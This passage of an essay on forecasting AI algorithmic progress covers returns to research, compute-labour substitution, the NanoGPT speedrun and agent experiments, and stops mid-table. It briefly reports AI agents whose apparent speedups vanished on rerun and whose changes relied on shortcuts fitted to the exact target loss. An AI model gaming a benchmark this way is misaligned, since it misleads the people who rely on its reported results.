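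Research input can speed up progress, but progress can also increase research input, and more data would not separate the two effects. For example, companies may hire more researchers because a field already looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that affects progress only through research input. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable in computer chess and did not find a convincing one.

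The equation itself may also fail when research input grows very fast. It sets no limit on how much work can be done in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, add that economists developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas AI forecasters apply it to inputs that may grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

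### Chips and the US economy

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms. They found that maintaining the regular doubling of computer chip density eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

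The 18-fold increase in research input is consistent with high returns to research. If it took about 45 years, research input grew by about 6.6 per cent a year (g_R = 0.064). Chip density that doubles every two years has a growth rate of 0.35, so r is above 5. In the US economy as a whole, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of only 0.27. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of research input produced far more progress in chips than in the wider economy.

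Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, argue that slow growth does not show that ideas are scarce. They matched US patents to census records of firms and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1 per cent rise in a firm's research spending was associated with 0.26 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent more at the end. Firms' patents do not explain why their growth slowed. Fort and colleagues also object that the equation can always fit the data if economists choose a new β for each industry and period.

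Patents are only a subset of ideas, and the objection matters less for algorithmic efficiency than for the economy. A forecaster needs to know how much compute new methods save, but not whether a slowdown comes from fewer ideas or less useful ones. The warning about other causes does apply, because if larger training runs or purchased data also raised A, dividing g_A by g_R attributes their contribution to researchers.

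The US data also can't show that research input caused the progress. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to these data, they estimated r at about 0.25 but could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research input had no effect on productivity. Forecasters therefore need other grounds for believing that more researchers produced more growth.

### Estimates for software

Computer chess provides much better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as research input and 255 measurements of the engine's strength between 2013 and 2024 as output. A gain of about 99 rating points is equivalent to doubling the engine's speed, so they could convert strength into efficiency.

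Research input and efficiency did not move closely together in this case, so the exponents could be estimated separately. The best fit gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 per cent a year) by that of tests (23 per cent) would give an r of 2.4, almost three times as high.

The simple ratio fails here because Stockfish's efficiency was not growing at a steady rate. With r at 0.83, tests growing by 23 per cent a year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent, so growth of 55 per cent should have been slowing down. The ratio can also be too low, if a field's research input has only recently started to grow faster and efficiency growth has not caught up yet.

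The estimate of λ roughly agrees with older work. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier econometric estimates of how strongly new ideas respond to research effort, most of them between 0.1 and 0.5. However, many of these studies counted patents, and tests of a chess engine are closer to experimental compute than to the number of researchers.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had little more than an average rate of progress, so they combined it with a deliberately vague prior for r, ranging from 0.03 to 37.5. They measured research input as the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

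| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 24 months | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 76 months | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. For reinforcement learning, efficiency means how much practice a system needs rather than how much compute. The 24-month figure for logic solvers combines one paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Counting researchers differently would also change every estimate. In a young field, the number of people working on the leading systems grows much faster than the number working on the subject overall, so counting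 only the first group gives a lower r.

Eth and Davidson used these estimates to calibrate r for AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They added a figure for algorithms of all kinds, whose efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year. US programming employment and the number of computer science degrees both grew by roughly 7 per cent a year, so r would be about 4. Nearly half of the algorithm families in the underlying study hardly improved, so the median is a poor guide to any single field.

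Their best guess for AI software was an r of 1 to 4. They went above the vision estimate of 1.4 because methods such as fine-tuning add to the gains from better training, and because efficiency figures understate the value of new capabilities. They thought each of these could as much as double r. They then cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world in which the amount of hardware stops growing, since researchers would have less compute for experiments and no new scales at which to look for easy improvements. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range includes both progress that fades quickly and progress that barely gets more difficult.

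Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. When they measured research input by the number of published papers, r came out above 1, and so did its whole 90 per cent interval. Their other method used the growth of OpenAI's own inputs after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Spending on compute had a growth rate of about 1.3 and staff numbers a growth rate of about 0.85. Compute made up roughly two thirds of the cost of research, so they gave it two thirds of the weight:

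g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

With efficiency tripling each year, r is 1.10 / 1.15, or about 0.96. Staff alone would give 1.3 and compute alone 0.85.

A single company's inputs leave out the outside research it benefits from. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower g_R and raise r. The size of this effect is unclear, because academic ideas may be less useful at the scale of frontier models.

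Anthropic's headcount has recently grown 2.7-fold a year, and its spending on compute for training, research and internal use has grown 4.9-fold a year. With the same weights, this gives a g_R of about 1.4. If inputs kept growing at that pace, efficiency growth would settle at about 3.8-fold a year if r is 0.96, or about twofold if r is 0.5.

### What counts as research input

The weighted average above assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, in which R equals compute to the power 0.67 multiplied by labour to the power 0.33. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest a compute share of about 60 per cent, near the bottom of the 59 to 75 per cent range that Ho and Whitfill considered. Lowering the compute exponent from 0.67 to 0.60 hardly affects r.

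The form of the function matters much more once the two inputs stop growing together. Whitfill and colleagues counted only experimental compute as research input in their main model. When they added labour in Cobb-Douglas form and let it keep growing, halving compute growth reduced the growth of AI time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Labour made little difference because they put most of the weight on compute. But using Cobb-Douglas also means assuming that extra labour can always partly make up for missing compute.

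AI labour complicates this further. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI adds to research input by doing more work with each unit of compute and by shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so the ones AI still can't do limit total research input.

How far labour can replace compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by designing experiments more carefully or choosing better ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually add little progress without more compute. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1.

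Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first specification combines research compute (K) and labour (L) directly:

R = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant γ is the weight on compute. A company that keeps its research costs as low as possible will use more compute per worker when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

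ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

The second specification replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. This number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, so if both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Each unit of compute became cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. With training compute added to the regression, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable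 from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

Suppose that compute has a weight of two thirds and stays fixed while labour increases, perhaps because AI systems start to do researchers' work.

| σ | Research input if labour rises 10-fold | Research input if labour rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 174 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
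| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |

If σ is 2.58, AI labour could keep research input growing long after spending on compute levelled off, but if σ is near zero, efficiency growth would depend on the supply of experiments, regardless of the number of researchers.

Values of σ just below 1 still allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That figure is consistent with roughly equal weights for compute and labour. With two thirds of the weight on compute, the maximum speed-up would be less than eightfold.

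### Why the data cannot settle it

The main weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for all four companies in every year. In Epoch AI's figures for 2024, OpenAI's final training runs were about a tenth of its research and development compute, which suggests that research used more compute than training. The two sources may define research and training differently, but the share of compute used for final runs also varies a good deal between companies.

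A fixed ratio of research to training compute causes the most problems for the second specification. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs, never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ reflects only how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute. Taken literally, the result would also mean that research input stayed constant for a decade while efficiency kept growing. This requires a β of about zero, which would contradict most of the evidence that ideas get harder to find.

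Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate of σ enormously, which should not have happened if the first specification were right. They take this as a point in favour of the second, though it would be more persuasive if they had measured research compute separately.

The first specification is not secure either. Its estimate falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and headcounts include staff who do no research. The trends may also have a common cause. If researchers became better at using large amounts of compute, both their pay and the compute per employee would rise, even if neither input could replace the other. Using local wages to correct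 for this hardly changed the results but could not make up for the missing compute data.

Better evidence would have to come mostly from AI companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, so that more promising projects don't systematically get more compute. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can learn from small experiments, and a shortage of compute matters less. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, although predicting a known method's performance is easier than finding out whether a new one will work.

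Companies could also help by publishing figures they already have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for the growth rate of efficiency inside each company and the shares of research spending that go to people, data, experiments and AI labour. Several years of those shares would show whether spending shifts towards compute as compute gets cheaper, without relying on the ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. Until companies publish these figures, a forecast in which compute and labour grow at different rates should include at least one case with σ above 1 and one with σ well below 1.

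## Measuring depletion in a record of single improvements

AI companies rarely publish how much each improvement saved or how long it took to find. Volunteers publish some of this in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible. Every contestant uses a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, but can change the model's architecture, the optimiser and the code that runs on the chips. Each new record comes with its code and a description of what changed.

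The contest began in May 2024 with a training time of about 45 minutes. By April 2026, after 82 records, contestants had cut the time to about 1.4 minutes, a 33-fold speedup. If the easy improvements were running out, each further gain should have taken more work, which we can roughly check using the contest's history.

### Deep and shallow improvements

METR classified the first 77 records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Muon, an optimiser that contestants invented in October 2024, was among the most original. It cut training time by 21 per cent, and Moonshot later used it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Another was Paired Head Attention, a new way for the model to relate tokens to each other, which cut training time by 3.1 per cent in January 2026.

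Shallow changes often saved as much or more. Halving a cap on the model's output scores, from 30 to 15, saved 4.8 per cent. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool, saved 30 per cent. The total speedup by record 77 was 31-fold. Shallow and moderately original changes together account for a factor of 21, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ideas.

Records that used directly imported techniques account for a 6.7-fold speedup, those that adapted existing techniques for 3.0-fold, and those that used contestants' own inventions for 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records were inventions. So contestants began by using up a stock of techniques that others had already developed.

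### Choosing the horizontal axis

Whether progress seems to have slowed depends on what it is plotted against. Against calendar time, it slowed sharply. Training time fell 14-fold in the first eight months, halving about every two months, but only 2.3-fold over the next 15 months, halving about once a year. But calendar time doesn't account for how much people worked. If half the contestants had left, progress would have slowed even if plenty of easy ideas remained.

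Record number is a crude proxy for effort. A forum comment, which relies on a summary by Google's Gemini, plots training time against record number on logarithmic scales and gives a slope of about −0.80 until near record 12, when contestants adopted FlexAttention, and about −0.53 afterwards. Doubling the number of records therefore cut the time by about 43 per cent before the break and about 31 per cent after it.

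A constant slope on these scales still means that each record saves less than the one before. At a slope of −0.53, the saving shrinks from about 2.7 per cent at record 20 to 0.7 per cent at record 80, but METR found that the average saving had stayed steady since early 2025. The truth may be in between. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the record times since January 2025, which give average savings of roughly 1.5 per cent per record from record 19 to 40, 1.6 per cent from 40 to 62, and 1.0 per cent from 62 to 82.

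Contestants also decide how many changes to put into one record. A later record combined a new optimiser, a large table of word sequences, a shallower network and several other changes, and cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. This counts as one step on a record-number axis, as does a software upgrade that saved 1 per cent.

Research hours are the best axis for a forecast because they correspond to research input, but they are also the hardest to obtain because contestants don't log them.

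### The cost of a one per cent speedup

To estimate the hours, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six records, which together saved 9.8 per cent and took about 142 hours. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion for every record and estimate the work involved. The model's estimates came to about 10 hours per 1 per cent, but they were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. This gives about 16 hours for each 1 per cent speedup since record 19, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

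A 33-fold gain is equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1 per cent (ln 33 / ln 1.01). At 16 hours each, they would have taken 5,600 hours. METR's estimate for the whole contest is only about 1,650 hours, because the early gains took much less time.

| | Up to record 19 | Records 19 to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2024 – January 2025 | January 2025 – April 2026 |
| Speedup | 14-fold | 2.3-fold |
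| Equivalent number of 1% gains | 266 | 84 |
| Estimated hours of work | 330 | 1,320 |
| Hours per 1% gain | 1.3 | 16 |

The work needed for each gain rose about twelvefold between the two periods. Contestants also worked about twice as many hours a month in the later period, so the slowdown in gains per month understates the rise in work per gain. However, the early hours exclude the work that went into developing the imported techniques. METR estimates that inventing a technique takes roughly eight times as much work per 1 per cent gain as importing one. Much of the twelvefold rise could therefore come from the shift towards inventions, as contestants ran out of ready-made techniques.

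Within the later period, METR found that the hours needed for each 1 per cent improvement stayed about the same, even as training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5, a doubling of efficiency. In the research production equation, this implies a difficulty exponent β of about zero. METR's researchers doubt that β would stay near zero over a wider range.

The caution is justified because one doubling is a short test. If returns to research, r, were 1.6, the work needed for a 1 per cent gain would rise by only about half over a doubling of efficiency, and estimates this rough could easily miss that increase. The six records in the interviews took from about 4 hours to more than 50 hours per 1 per cent gain. The AI's estimates agreed only weakly with what the contestants remembered. For one record that took 40 hours of reading and experiments, the AI estimated about 7 hours.

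Failed attempts are a more serious problem, because both contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If good ideas become rarer, people will spend more hours on failures before each success, but the successful code may look no different. An AI that reads mainly that code could then report constant effort per improvement while the true effort was rising. The interviews partly make up for this. Neither contestant thought that improvements had become quicker to find with experience, because scarcer ideas had offset their better tools and intuition. The steady effort per improvement may therefore be the net effect of depletion and learning.

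The choice of when to start counting research hours matters even more. Suppose that efficiency is proportional to cumulative research hours raised to the power r. Between record 19 and record 82, cumulative hours within the contest rose fivefold and efficiency rose 2.3-fold, so r is ln 2.3 / ln 5, or about 0.5. But if outside researchers put in 10,000 relevant hours before the contest began, the total including those hours rose by only 13 per cent, and r is about 7. Nobody has counted the outside hours, so the record can't give a reliable r, although it can show how the hours needed for each improvement changed.

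Large late gains also make depletion hard to measure. In October 2026 Brunborg cut the training time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a bigger proportional gain than all the previous records since January 2025 combined. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table records which tokens usually follow a given sequence, and the model learns how much weight to give the table. At METR's rate, a sixfold speedup would take about 2,900 hours, or almost a year and a half of full-time work for one person. A smooth depletion curve fitted in April would have made such a jump look very unlikely.

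### The apple-picking model

An average cost per gain also ignores who is doing the work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while an AI agent picks faster but can reach only the lower branches. Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. The share still on the tree is

remaining = h × e^(−s_H x_H − s_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−s_H x_H)

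Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and s_H and s_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which humans and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only humans can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples and, for the same money, finds them ten times as fast as a person (h = 0.3, s_A = 10, s_H = 1).

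| Amount spent | Remaining after human work alone | Remaining after agent work alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.34 | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 37% | 70% |
| 2 | 14% | 70% |

The agent is far ahead at first but can never get below 70 per cent. In this example, the two perform equally well at a budget of about 0.34, which METR calls the agent's expenditure horizon. Running the agent again with another 0.34 would achieve almost nothing, whereas a person who spent twice as much would keep making progress.

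Rearranging the equation shows why Cunningham and Shetty expect one-time jumps:

remaining = e^(−s_H x_H) × [h × e^(−s_A x_A) + (1 − h)]

Once the agent stops, the factor in brackets is constant, so people continue from a better position but at the same proportional rate as before. In the example, the agent is worth using until it has cost about 0.135, when 78 per cent of the apples remain. People working alone would have spent 0.25 to reach the same point, so the agent produces a one-time saving of about 0.115.

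In most other models of AI research, AI either multiplies researchers' productivity or adds to their number, and both speed up progress for as long as the AI is in use. In the apple-picking model, only a more capable agent, with a larger h, produces another jump. Cunningham and Shetty note that the jumps could look like smooth progress if developers release new models often. The equation leaves out the possibility that human discoveries create new improvements that agents can reach. If agents' improvements to AI raise the next generation's reach enough, the jumps could sustain themselves.

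People remove the same proportion of the remaining apples with each unit of spending. If training time is proportional to the number of apples remaining, each 1 per cent speedup costs the same, however much work people have already done. The research production equation gives the same result only if β is zero.

METR's steady 16 hours therefore fits the simple version of the apple-picking model, but only weakly supports it. Cunningham and Shetty also show that the model can match the research production equation with any positive β if efficiency depends differently on the number of apples picked. A forecaster still has to estimate how fast gains become harder for people to find.

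### What agents have added so far

METR tested the model's main prediction by giving six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran the code. GPT-5.5 sped up the code by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, with expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. As expected, gains mostly came quickly at first and then very slowly, though the newer models were still finding small improvements after spending thousands of dollars.

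These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1 per cent gain cost people only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the remaining changes relied on shortcuts that only work for this exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reaches 3.28.

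The equation also implies that an agent should achieve the same proportional gain regardless of how much work people have already done, because the factor in brackets does not depend on x_H. The evidence is mixed. Andrej Karpathy, the author of nanochat, had an agent try about 700 changes to it over two days and got an 11 per cent improvement, much more than METR's agents achieved on the heavily optimised speedrun. But the projects and agents differed, and record 78 already included some agents' work, which should reduce what later agents can find.

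Another experiment suggests that agents depend on people for new ideas. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. After about 10,000 runs, both had beaten the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus had reached 2,930. They were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. But neither could improve the baseline when the researchers required original ideas, and both needed new human records to keep advancing.

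Newer models get closer to the human record. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on the same version of the contest, where the starting point is 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of that gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent. Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in its first day and 2,726 after almost nine days, so half of its progress came after the first day. An h estimated from the models of early 2026 would have been too low within months.

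### From the speedrun to frontier training

The speedrun's model has only 124 million parameters. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compares the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow common bacteria, and thinks it unlikely to produce a substantial advance. Muon is a strong counterexample, but it is only one of 82 records. Small runs also can't reveal scale-dependent improvements, which may account for much of the progress at the frontier. An idea that stops working at this scale may still produce large gains in a larger model, so depletion could be faster in the contest than at the frontier.

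Training time can also fall for reasons other than algorithmic efficiency. A table in the same post gives rough savings for 16 changes made in 2025. Ten changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds, and six engineering changes, such as faster data loading, saved about 9 seconds, roughly a third of the total. The engineering changes don't count towards A because they don't reduce the number of operations. Brunborg's lookup table complicates the measurement further because it uses extra processors and far more text. It helps a small model reach a set loss, but that doesn't show it would make a frontier model more capable.

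Changes in who takes part can also look like depletion. By April 2026 the contest had 38 contributors, ten of whom accounted for 90 per cent of the speedup. One contestant METR interviewed spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the rules, and about ten minutes on the latest. An influx of beginners would therefore raise the average time spent per gain even if ideas were as plentiful as before. The same contestant also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking about and discussing ideas, equal to almost a third of the 1,650 hours estimated for the whole contest. METR left this time out of the 16-hour figure.

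The largest difference from frontier research may be the price of experiments. The two contestants each used only $3,000 to $4,000 of compute for all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. METR could therefore ignore compute when estimating the human effort behind a gain. AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff, and testing an idea near the frontier gets more expensive as models grow. The total cost of a gain could therefore rise even if their researchers needed the same number of hours for each one.

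## Joining the curves into one forecast

Forecasters project effective compute by multiplying projected physical compute by projected algorithmic efficiency. Some extend the past rate of efficiency gains until efficiency nears an assumed ceiling, regardless of research budgets. Others model efficiency as depending on research input, which in turn depends on investment, so a slowdown in spending eventually slows the growth of both physical compute and efficiency.

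The two methods give the same forecast as long as research input keeps growing at its past rate, since both then continue the same trend. If that growth slows, the forecasts can differ widely. For example, if efficiency has been tripling every year and the growth of research input falls from 100 to 10 per cent a year, extending the trend still gives a 243-fold gain over the next five years, while the research production equation gives 15- to 31-fold.

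### Efficiency as a trend with a ceiling

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model extends a trend up to a ceiling. It estimates when developers could first train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In each simulated future, that happens in the first year in which

A × I × F > T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, I is the money spent on the largest training run, F is the number of operations a dollar buys, and T is the effective compute that transformative AI requires.

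T is the most speculative term. Epoch AI extrapolated a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model would need to write so much like an expert that human judges could tell the two apart only after reading something as long as a scientific paper. Automating research may take less compute than imitating people this well, so the result is closer to an upper bound. Epoch AI therefore moved every estimate two sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude. For example, 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰.

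The efficiency path depends on three random draws:

A = κ(10^(b × m × n), 10^a)

The base rate b is the yearly gain in OOM, the domain multiplier m adjusts it for the kind of AI being forecast, n is the number of years since 2022, and a is the ceiling in OOM. κ is the same function that bends spending towards its limit. The base rate comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for computer vision, an efficiency gain of 0.4 OOM, or 2.5 times, a year. Epoch AI polled its staff for the multiplier and the ceiling. The multiplier has a median of 0.66, so the staff expected slower progress in potentially transformative models than in vision. The median ceiling is 5.2 OOM, a 160,000-fold gain, with an 80 per cent interval from about 180-fold to a trillion-fold.

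Anyone reproducing the model has to choose between two base rates. The article gives 0.4 OOM a year, but the simulation in its appendix draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55. The appendix is probably out of date, because the distribution's 80 per cent interval, 0.35 to 0.75, matches a staff poll that Epoch AI replaced with the vision estimate in July 2023. With the median multiplier, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.3 a year at the appendix's rate and 1.8 at the article's, a tenfold difference over a decade.

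With the appendix's values and the median ceiling, efficiency follows this path:

| Years after 2022 | Trend as a share of the ceiling | Efficiency gain | Yearly growth at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 1% | 1,600-fold | 2.3 times |
| 11.5 | 10% | 15,300-fold | 2.2 times |
| 14.3 | 100% | 102,000-fold | 1.6 times |
| 15.6 | 300% | 153,000-fold | 1.1 times |

The ceiling has almost no effect for more than eleven years. When the trend reaches a tenth of the ceiling, efficiency is only 5 per cent below the trend and growing about 5 per cent more slowly. Growth then almost stops within about four years.

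If depletion made ideas gradually harder to find, with a difficulty exponent β of 0.32, a constant research effort would produce only a twentieth of its original growth rate by the time efficiency had risen 15,300-fold. The κ function instead makes growth stop late, as it might when algorithms approach a theoretical limit, so it is a poor model of depletion. Lowering the ceiling would only make growth stop sooner.

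Across all the draws, Epoch AI's model gave a 57 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2030, 85 per cent by 2050 and 91 per cent by 2100. The median year was 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. The probability rises by only 6 percentage points in the second half of the century, probably because by then, in most simulated futures, efficiency is close to its ceiling and spending can grow only as fast as the world economy.

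Epoch AI notes that models of this type can give wider ranges than models of the underlying economics and can overstate the chance of a very long wait. One reason may be that a simulated future can combine slow efficiency growth with a low ceiling, and the model does not account for more capable AI speeding up research or attracting investment.

In the model, efficiency also doesn't depend on spending. With the faster spending growth that Epoch AI adopted in October 2023, the cost of a training run would reach its median ceiling around 2030. Efficiency would keep growing at nearly its full rate until about 2034, adding another 1.5 OOM (about 30x). This could happen if research budgets keep rising after training runs stop getting more expensive. If the same shortage of money limits both, the model overstates efficiency growth in those years.

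### Efficiency driven by research input

The research production equation describes how efficiency growth responds to a slowdown. In logarithms, it is

ln g_A = ln θ − β × ln A + λ × ln R

Over time, ln A rises at the rate g_A and ln R at the rate g_R, while ln θ is constant. Differentiating therefore gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ × g_R − β × g_A

Growing research input speeds up efficiency growth, and past progress slows it down. When the two effects balance, efficiency grows at the steady rate r × g_R, where r is λ/β and g_R is the growth rate of research input. If research input suddenly grows more slowly, the efficiency growth rate g_A is above its new steady rate and falls toward it, quickly at first and then more slowly.

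For a constant g_R, the equation has an exact solution. Let g₀ be the growth rate of efficiency when the slowdown begins, and let g* = r × g_R be the new steady rate. After t years,

g_A(t) = g* / (1 − (1 − g*/g₀) × e^(−λ × g_R × t))

and efficiency has risen by a factor of

(1 + (g₀/g*) × (e^(λ × g_R × t) − 1))^(1/β)

Suppose that research input has been doubling and efficiency tripling every year, so that r is about 1.6 and g₀ is 1.10. Growth in research input then drops overnight to 10 per cent a year, which makes g_R 0.095 and g* 0.15. If λ is 0.5, β is 0.32. At the moment of the slowdown, λ × g_R is 0.05 and β × g_A is 0.35, so efficiency growth starts to shrink at a rate of about 30 per cent a year.

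| Years after the slowdown | Yearly growth (λ = 0.5) | Total gain (λ = 0.5) | Yearly growth (λ = 1) | Total gain (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 times | 1 | 3.0 times | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 times | 2.6-fold | 2.0 times | 2.4-fold |
| 2 | 2.0 times | 5.7-fold | 1.7 times | 4.3-fold |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 11-fold | 1.5 times | 7.0-fold |
| 4 | 1.7 times | 19-fold | 1.4 times | 10-fold |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 31-fold | 1.4 times | 15-fold |
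| 10 | 1.4 times | 215-fold | 1.3 times | 55-fold |

In both cases growth falls toward 1.16 times a year but is still well above that after ten years. Doubling λ while keeping r fixed makes everything happen twice as fast, so growth after five years with λ at 1 is the same as after ten years with λ at 0.5. Two forecasters who agree on r could therefore still differ by a factor of two over five years.

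A forecaster who used the new steady rate immediately would predict a gain of only 2.1-fold over the five years, a mistake at least as serious as ignoring depletion. With λ at 0.5, efficiency growth takes 2.7 years to move halfway to its new steady rate and another 4.5 years to cover half of the remaining distance.

A fall to 10 per cent is severe. Chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.49 a year, so even a constant budget would buy more research compute each year. Growth in total research input would slow this much only if budgets shrank or if the main constraint were staff, whose numbers can easily level off.

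The calculation also treats the whole threefold gain as the result of new research. If some of it came from using existing methods in larger runs, a slowdown in training compute removes that part immediately. Suppose training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, ε (the extra efficiency growth from each unit of compute growth) is a third, and training compute then stops growing. New research accounts for only a 1.9-fold annual gain in the original trend. Applying the transition equation to that part alone, with λ at 0.5, gives a 7-fold gain over five years instead of 31-fold.

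### When compute is the only research input

Whitfill and colleagues, who count only experimental compute as research input, forecast METR's time horizon, which measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. Their model starts from the assumption that time horizon (Y) depends only on effective compute. Its growth rate is then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1 per cent more effective compute. Efficiency follows the research production equation, so in the long run g_A is r times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the equation becomes

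g_Y = γ × (1 + r) × g

From 2019 to 2025, time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizon. This proportionality is the main result, and it depends on all of these assumptions. It rules out AI researchers continuing to speed up progress without more compute.

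Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share nearly the same methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. After they corrected for the balance between model size and training data, a single slope of about 0.45 explained 95 per cent of the variation within the families. But they had only two families, estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and saw some sign that the line flattens at the top.

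A rough check supports the result. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at almost the same rate, so γ × (1 + r) is close to 1. With γ at 0.45, r must be about 1.2, which is not far from the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill's work on OpenAI.

With OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model gives these delays:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
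|---|---|
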